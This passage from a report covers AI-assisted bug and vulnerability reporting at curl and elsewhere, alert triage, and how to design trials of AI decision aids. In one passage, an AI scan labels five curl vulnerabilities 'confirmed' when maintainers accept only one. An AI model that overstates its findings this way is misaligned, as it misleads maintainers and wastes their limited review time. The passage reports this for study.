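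By autumn the load had grown further, and for several days in October curl received about ten reports a day (Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026). Most were not made up. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that false reports of the old kind had practically disappeared, and that every recent report had involved AI. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that fixed 22 real vulnerabilities and came out weeks early because one of them was serious.

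From 26 October, curl asked people to submit low- or medium-severity vulnerability reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix the flaws. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The team considered dismissing low-severity reports but decided against it, because another body can add a genuine vulnerability to the public catalogue if the project refuses to.

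Stenberg classed 80% of the OSS Scanner findings as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Part of the difference probably comes from the team's rising standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which complicates any comparison over time.

### 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues looked for similar changes across 101 open-source projects. They classified 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026 with one language model and then again with a second, and three people settled the disagreements. They identified AI involvement in 0.7% of the 2024 reports and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. These figures are probably too low, because the method depends on signs of AI use in the discussion, and many people don't mention using AI.

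In most of the 3,000 reports that involved AI, a person had run into the bug and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. In 396 of them, AI had found the bug, usually by reading the source code.

Among AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points per quarter. But the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers decide the easy reports first, this selective verification could raise the valid share among decided reports without any improvement in the reports as a whole. After adjustment for project and date, AI-involved reports were no more or less likely to be valid than others.

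The uncertainty is greatest for bugs that AI discovered. Maintainers confirmed about 26% of those reports and left 62% undecided, so the share that are valid could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Maintainers took an average of 0.93 fewer actions on each of these reports than on comparable ones, and reports without AI averaged 2 actions. Fewer than a fifth of the AI-discovered bug reports received any reply within 30 days. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no verdict, and 71 of those had no comments.

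Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a fault that no user has met, especially when nobody is there to answer questions. Giving these reports little attention may be a sensible use of limited time, or maintainers may be discounting them because earlier AI reports were bad. The data do not show which explanation is right, and either way the maintainers are not learning how good these reports are. Reports in which AI had only helped a person received 0.46 more actions than average.

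A *reproducer* is a short program or set of steps that makes the bug appear. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that AI had explicitly written (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of others. With so few AI-written reproducers, the plausible range for their rejection rate is about 11% to 41%. Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug still had more than twice the odds of being valid, while using AI to write the text made no difference to those odds.

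### Untested ideas in science

If AI makes scientific ideas easy to generate while testing stays slow, as Cory-Wright argues, the queue of untested ideas will keep growing.

A laboratory can discover more even while its backlog grows. Suppose it has 10 ideas a month and tests 4, so its backlog grows by 6. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and saves enough time for a fifth test, the backlog grows by 15 a month. The laboratory now tests more ideas, but whether it discovers more depends mainly on whether it can pick the best five of the 20. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings before the work were only weakly related to ratings afterward, which suggests that picking the best ideas is hard.

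Leaving a hypothesis unchecked usually does less harm than leaving a security alert unchecked, because a hypothesis can wait. But just as people may start to ignore alerts after repeated false alarms, a scientist who has tested several AI proposals without success may stop reading them.

### What the remedies may miss

Raising the alert threshold reduces the load at once. If a stricter threshold leaves the team in the first example with 40 alerts, 7 of them real, the team finds 7 cases a day instead of 4. The other 3 real cases no longer raise an alert. With no backlog to show that cases are being missed, the team may conclude that it has the problem under control.

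Grouping or silencing repeats is safer when a repeat adds no information. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, so silencing those repeats would have lost almost nothing. They overrode only 88% of repeated reminders, so the same rule would have suppressed the 12% that they eventually accepted. Grouping has a different risk in security, where an analyst who closes 50 related alerts as harmless may also dismiss a real attack among them. Duplicates can also be informative, because an attacker could probably find a flaw that seven people have reported.

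Limits on submitters reduce volume regardless of quality. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI, which delays good proposals as much as bad ones. Ending rewards can discourage good researchers along with bad ones, and a pause only postpones the work. Filtering out AI-written reports would be worse because, as Ding and colleagues argue, detectors of AI text test a report's origin, not its correctness. AI now contributes to every report curl receives, so such a filter would remove every report.

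Asking for proof with each report shifts some of the checking to the sender. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg asks for a self-contained reproducer that the security team can run. Liu and colleagues tried stricter rules on 53 bugs that AI had helped them find. They reran every reproducer on the latest version, had a colleague review it and named a person to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the bugs, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14. That is a 70% acceptance rate, compared with 26% for AI-discovered bugs in their main data. But these bugs came from *fuzzing*, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails, and fuzzing reports were already more likely to be valid.

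Someone can prove that a behaviour occurs without showing that it matters. Stenberg complains of AI reports that combine options in ways no real user would. In May, a Claude Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the team accepted only one, and three of the others described documented behaviour. Requiring proof can also exclude real flaws that are hard to reproduce, such as those that depend on precise timing.

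AI can also do the triage. In the bug report study, AI had a part in 0.07% of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.4% in 2026, mostly to examine code and suggest fixes. A good filter could reduce both overload and learned inattention by leaving people with fewer alerts and a larger share of real ones. If it passes 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, the team in the first example receives 27 alerts a day, can check them all, and finds 9 of the 10 real ones. A third of the alerts it receives are now real, so people have more reason to look carefully.

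An AI filter's errors are harder to see than those of an overloaded team. If the same model proposes and triages hypotheses, a false one that seemed plausible the first time will probably seem plausible again. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, and each dismissed at least 40% of the alerts from a recorded attack. Suppose 10 of a team's 100 alerts are real, and a filter loses 40% of the real ones. A team that can check 40 alerts would find about 4 real ones by picking at random, but 6 with the filter if it passes no more than 40 alerts. A team that can check 70 would find about 7 at random, but at most 6 with the filter.

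## How should an evaluation be designed?

A hospital, security operations centre or laboratory should measure what an AI system adds before everyone starts using it, because afterwards there will be no non-users for comparison. A sound evaluation has six steps: define what counts as a confirmed hypothesis before anybody sees a result, run the system without showing staff its output, randomise its use, investigate each hypothesis without knowing where it came from, continue for several months, and report the results of every stage. Each step prevents a particular error.

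### Define a confirmed hypothesis

The team should write down in advance what counts as confirmed, who decides, by what date, and how to count hypotheses that nobody could settle. Otherwise people can pick the definition that suits the result. The precision of the 45 AI reports that curl received was 11% or 91%, depending on whether ordinary bugs counted as confirmed.

In a hospital, two doctors could review each patient's record without knowing whether an alert had fired. In a security operations center, an analyst from another shift could judge each case from the full logs. A laboratory could require a minimum effect relative to an untreated control, repeated in a second batch of cells.

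Definitions can also change during a study. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016 from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ damage. Models trained on the old definition perform erratically when evaluators apply the new one. If a definition changes during a study, the team should keep the original for the main result and also report results under the new one.

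The team also has to specify the effect it wants to measure, which statisticians call the *estimand*. This includes which people or cases the trial covers, what the AI is compared with, and how to treat events such as staff ignoring an alert. Counting everyone who had the system, whether or not they used it, measures the effect of adopting it. Counting only the cases in which people followed the AI's advice would overstate its benefit if they mostly followed it on easy cases. The team should record hours as well as hit rates, since a hit rate doesn't measure time saved.

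### Run the system silently

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, the system works on live cases but the people handling them don't see its output. This catches systems that did well in development but fail where they will be used. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and the format of the images had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two silent datasets.

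Silence also stops the alerts from changing the outcomes that evaluators use to score them, as live sepsis alerts can.

In a silent trial, someone still has to check whether the system's output is correct. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, most of which reported measures like AUROC and precision. Far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patients. Investigating a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases would address this. The team also needs a rule for emergencies, since it can't ignore an attack or a dying patient that appears in the silent log. A senior person outside the trial could see the most urgent alerts and step in, and the team would report those cases separately.

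Running the system silently for a few weeks also shows how common true cases are and how many alerts staff would get each day. It can't show how people would respond, so *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as preparation for randomised ones. Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, but a research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is writing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

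### Choose what to randomise

The evaluation team should assign the AI at random. If staff choose, the keenest people or the easiest cases may end up in the AI group. The team can randomise by case, person or time period, but learning and spillover between colleagues distort the results differently in each design.

If the team randomises cases, each analyst or doctor handles some with the AI and some without, so differences in skill cancel out. But people learn from the AI, so a doctor who saw it suggest a rare disease on Monday may think of that disease on Tuesday in a case without the AI, which makes the control cases look better. Both groups of cases also take up the same people's time. If the AI shortens the work on half the alerts, analysts have more time for the other half. If alerts with AI support are handled first, the others wait longer and look worse.

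Even a little spillover greatly increases the number of hypotheses a trial needs. Suppose the AI raises the hit rate from 10% to 15%, but people apply what they learn from it to the control cases and raise their hit rate to 12%. The measured difference falls from five points to three, and the trial needs about 2,000 investigated hypotheses in each arm to detect it, instead of about 680.

If the team randomises people, as Microsoft did in its phishing trial, the control group doesn't learn from the AI directly. They can still learn from colleagues who have it, especially in a hospital, where several people look after the same patient. Randomising whole wards or shifts reduces this spillover but leaves fewer units to compare. People also differ in skill, so a trial needs many of them.

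Randomising by time period suits a small team. The whole team uses the system in randomly chosen weeks and works without it in the others, so nobody can pass its advice to a colleague who is working without it that week. But people remember what they learned from one week to the next, and they may put off hard cases until the AI is back. Weeks also differ, for example when a phishing campaign starts. Discarding data from the first few days after each switch reduces the effect of unfinished work, but not the effect of what people have learned.

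In a stepped-wedge trial like SCREEN, no ward stops using the AI once it starts, so staff don't have to unlearn anything. Fosset and colleagues seem to go too far in describing this design as effectively ruling out bias from trends over time. Later periods contain more wards with the AI, so the result depends on a statistical model of the trend, as it did in SCREEN when COVID-19 arrived.

Randomising by week is probably the best choice for a SOC with ten analysts, and a stepped wedge is probably best for a group of hospitals. A laboratory comparing AI hypotheses with human ones can randomise the hypotheses themselves, for example by testing them in random order and at random positions on the plate, because cells don't learn from one test to the next.

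### Work out how many hypotheses to investigate

Suppose people working alone have a hit rate of p₁ and people with the AI have a hit rate of p₂. The number of investigated hypotheses that each arm needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Telling 10% from 15% takes 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 per arm. Telling 10% from 20% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 per arm.

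These figures assume that every result is independent. If one person investigates 25 hypotheses, that person's skill affects all 25. The *intra-person correlation* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). When the team randomises people, it has to multiply the sample by:

1 + (hypotheses per person − 1) × correlation

With 25 hypotheses each and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2.

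| Hit rates to tell apart | Per arm, if independent | Per arm, at 25 per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 430 | 18 |

Giving each person more hypotheses doesn't help much. At 100 hypotheses each, the first comparison would still need 41 people per arm, and no number of hypotheses per person could bring that below 34. Randomising cases avoids most of this problem because each person contributes to both arms, but a team has to weigh the benefit of needing fewer people against the spillover.

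Most published trials are much smaller. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 medical trials with a median of 186 participants per trial. With one hypothesis per participant, a trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 25%, but not a smaller one. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites another review of 39 trials, in which a fifth reported no power calculation and 18% were too small for the effect they were designed to detect.

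### When a laboratory can test only a few

A laboratory that needs weeks for each test can't investigate 680 hypotheses, but it can do better than testing only five.

A laboratory can test an AI system's hypotheses in two stages. Suppose the laboratory's usual hit rate is 10%, and it would adopt the AI if the AI's rate were 30%. It tests ten AI hypotheses and stops if no more than one succeeds. Otherwise it tests 19 more and adopts the AI if at least six of the 29 succeed. A system with a 10% hit rate would pass less than 5% of the time and need only 15 tests on average, while a system with a 30% hit rate would pass about 80% of the time. Early cancer trials often use such designs. The weakness is that the 10% comes from past projects, which may have been harder or easier than the ones the AI is tested on.

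Pairing avoids that weakness. For each research question, a scientist writes down a hypothesis before seeing the AI's, and the laboratory tests both in the same batch of cells. If the two hypotheses are the same, both the scientist and the AI get credit for a success, which the design of the liver study did not allow. Pairing also requires fewer tests when some questions are harder than others. Suppose both hypotheses succeed on 6% of questions, only the AI's on 14%, and only the scientist's on 4%. About 140 pairs are then enough to distinguish the AI's 20% success rate from the scientist's 10%, compared with 200 hypotheses in each of two separate arms.

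When hits are rare, a laboratory can put several candidates in one dish and test them separately only if the dish responds. With a hit rate of 1% and ten candidates per dish, 100 candidates take about 20 tests on average. However, a toxic drug can hide the effect of a useful one in the same dish.

Laboratories can also share the work. If 20 laboratories followed one protocol and each tested ten hypotheses per arm, together they would test 200 per arm. They would need a shared registry that lists each hypothesis before anyone tests it and records the outcome, including failures. In the earlier example, where 20 laboratories each test five AI proposals, readers of the registry would see about 20 successes in 100, which gives a plausible range of 13% to 29% for the success rate, instead of seeing only the luckiest laboratory's result.

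### Investigate without knowing the source

People may work harder on a hypothesis from a source they trust, or give up sooner on one from a source they don't. To prevent this, someone outside the investigation should put the AI and human hypotheses into one list, in the same format and style, and identify them to the investigators only by number. At the end, the investigators can guess whether each hypothesis came from the AI or a human. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

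In a trial of people working with the AI, participants know whether they have it, but the people judging the outcomes don't need to know. Of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, 37% had no blinding, 32% blinded one party and 3% blinded two. The other 28% didn't report whether anyone was blinded.

Other safeguards take little extra effort. Participants can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and the team can plant errors to see how many the participants catch. The team could also add a third group that gets the AI's ordering without its verdicts, as in the phishing trial, to learn whether the benefit comes from the ordering or the verdicts.

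### Continue until people are used to the system

A short trial measures people's first reactions. If doctors' response to alerts fell steadily in the 36-week trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, a four-week trial would have captured less than two points of the 15-point drop. A short trial can also undervalue a system, because people are still learning to use it. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues say in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022) that users adjust their trust as they gain experience, and that understanding this helps researchers decide when to start collecting data in a comparative trial.

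A reasonable plan for evaluating alerts is to discard the data from a few weeks of practice, run for at least six to nine months, and report results by month. Tracking the system's accuracy isn't enough because, as Fosset and colleagues point out, a model can stay accurate while its alerts stop leading to action. The team should also test people without the AI at the end, in case their unaided skill has declined.

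### Report the whole funnel

For each arm, evaluators should report the number of cases, hypotheses proposed, hypotheses people read, investigations, and confirmed, refuted and undecided results. They should also report how many confirmed hypotheses changed what anybody did, and audit a random sample of the hypotheses that nobody chose to investigate. If they report only the last two or three stages, readers can't see what was filtered out earlier.

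Percentages are also easy to misread without the counts behind them. Fosset and colleagues write that the first Epic sepsis model identified only 7% of the sepsis cases it was meant to detect, but its recall at Michigan was 33%. The 7% appears to be the share of the 2,552 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and staff had not treated in time (183 patients), which measures the model's added value rather than its recall.

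### What the guidelines require

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the first small studies in which an AI affects real patients. Vasey and colleagues published it after consulting 151 experts, and it has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report how they trained the users, how often people used the system, when and why they disagreed with it, any changes to it during the study, errors and harm, and how users' performance changed with experience. A comparison group is optional at this stage because small studies provide little evidence of effectiveness.

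CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and its companion SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols. Both date from 2020. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 37 in the general checklist for trials. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against those items, and their results can stand beside those of Martindale and colleagues, whose review covered AI of all kinds:

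| Item | AI of all kinds (65 trials) | Generative AI (74 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
| What happened to poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 36% |
| How the output affected decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met when it didn't apply, while Ko and colleagues counted an item as met only when the report covered every part of it. The missing version numbers are a problem in both. Only 10 of the 65 trials and 9 of the 74 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI.

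*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) also found poor compliance with DECIDE-AI among 19 early studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease. The studies reported 30% of the items specific to AI and 85% of the general ones. Nine of the 19 appeared before the guideline did, so these figures partly reflect how researchers reported studies without it. Complete reporting also doesn't make a study sound, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign of good methods.

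Newer checklists include STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025), for studies that develop or evaluate language models. TRIPOD-LLM requires the model's name, version and last training date, but it is not designed for randomised trials. Ko and colleagues therefore want an extension of CONSORT-AI for generative AI. It would require trial reports to give the exact model version, the dates of use, the system prompt, the settings, and whether people used the public website or the API.

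Details such as a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, can change results. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases 250 times at each of several temperatures. Its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% at the highest, and the average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to about 26.

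### When the model changes before the trial ends

A trial can take years, and the developer may replace the model several times before the trial ends. The simplest solution is to use one version throughout. A team can do that with a model it runs on its own computers, but companies often update commercial models without announcing what changed. Even if the version stays fixed, the result may be about a system nobody still uses.

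DECIDE-AI reports that its experts disagreed about changing a system during a study. They saw benefits in early studies, where the aim is to improve the system, but considered changes questionable in a comparative trial unless the protocol included them. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers file a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the updates they may make and how they will test them. Fosset and colleagues suggest that a trial's protocol should include the same information and specify what would trigger a pause or a return to the old version.

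A *platform trial* goes further by testing a series of versions under one protocol, with new versions joining as arms and old ones dropping out. The trial should keep some cases without any AI, or it will show only how each version compares with the last. If 10% of cases are handled without AI, distinguishing a 10% hit rate from a 15% one takes about 330 hypotheses without the AI and 2,900 with it. That is more than the 680 per arm needed with an equal split, but a busy hospital or SOC may investigate that many anyway. But once the AI clearly saves lives, withholding it from anyone becomes hard to justify.

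A new version can first run silently beside the old one on the same cases, so that people need to investigate only the cases where the two disagree. If both versions give the same verdict on 9,700 of 10,000 alerts, only the other 300 can show which is more accurate. This is probably the test of an update that takes the least work, although it can't show whether people will respond to the new version differently.

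Fosset and colleagues propose rules for what to do between trials. In their example, a sepsis model becomes less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group, engineers adjust the model, and the new version runs silently for seven days before it goes live. If the fault may have harmed patients, a new randomised trial follows.

The rules are sensible, but seven days is short. The three hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had thirteen or fourteen septic patients a day. If half were 70 or over, a week would produce about 47, and an estimate of recall would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in recall but not a moderate one.

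Monitoring also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the AI's effect from everything else that changed. If alerts lead to early treatment and the flagged patients recover, a model retrained on those records may wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk. Fosset and colleagues recommend statistical methods that estimate what would have happened under another version of the AI. These methods depend on assumptions about what else changed at the same time, so randomising the date of each update is safer where possible.

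For AI systems that never stop changing, *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes trials in which the AI keeps learning from patients' outcomes. It cites as a precedent early drug trials, which have used incoming results for more than 30 years to decide which treatment the next patient gets. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the drugs in those trials stay the same and only the assignment of patients to them changes. A trial of a constantly changing AI can measure only the whole arrangement, including the rules for updating the AI, so its result stops applying if the developer changes those rules.
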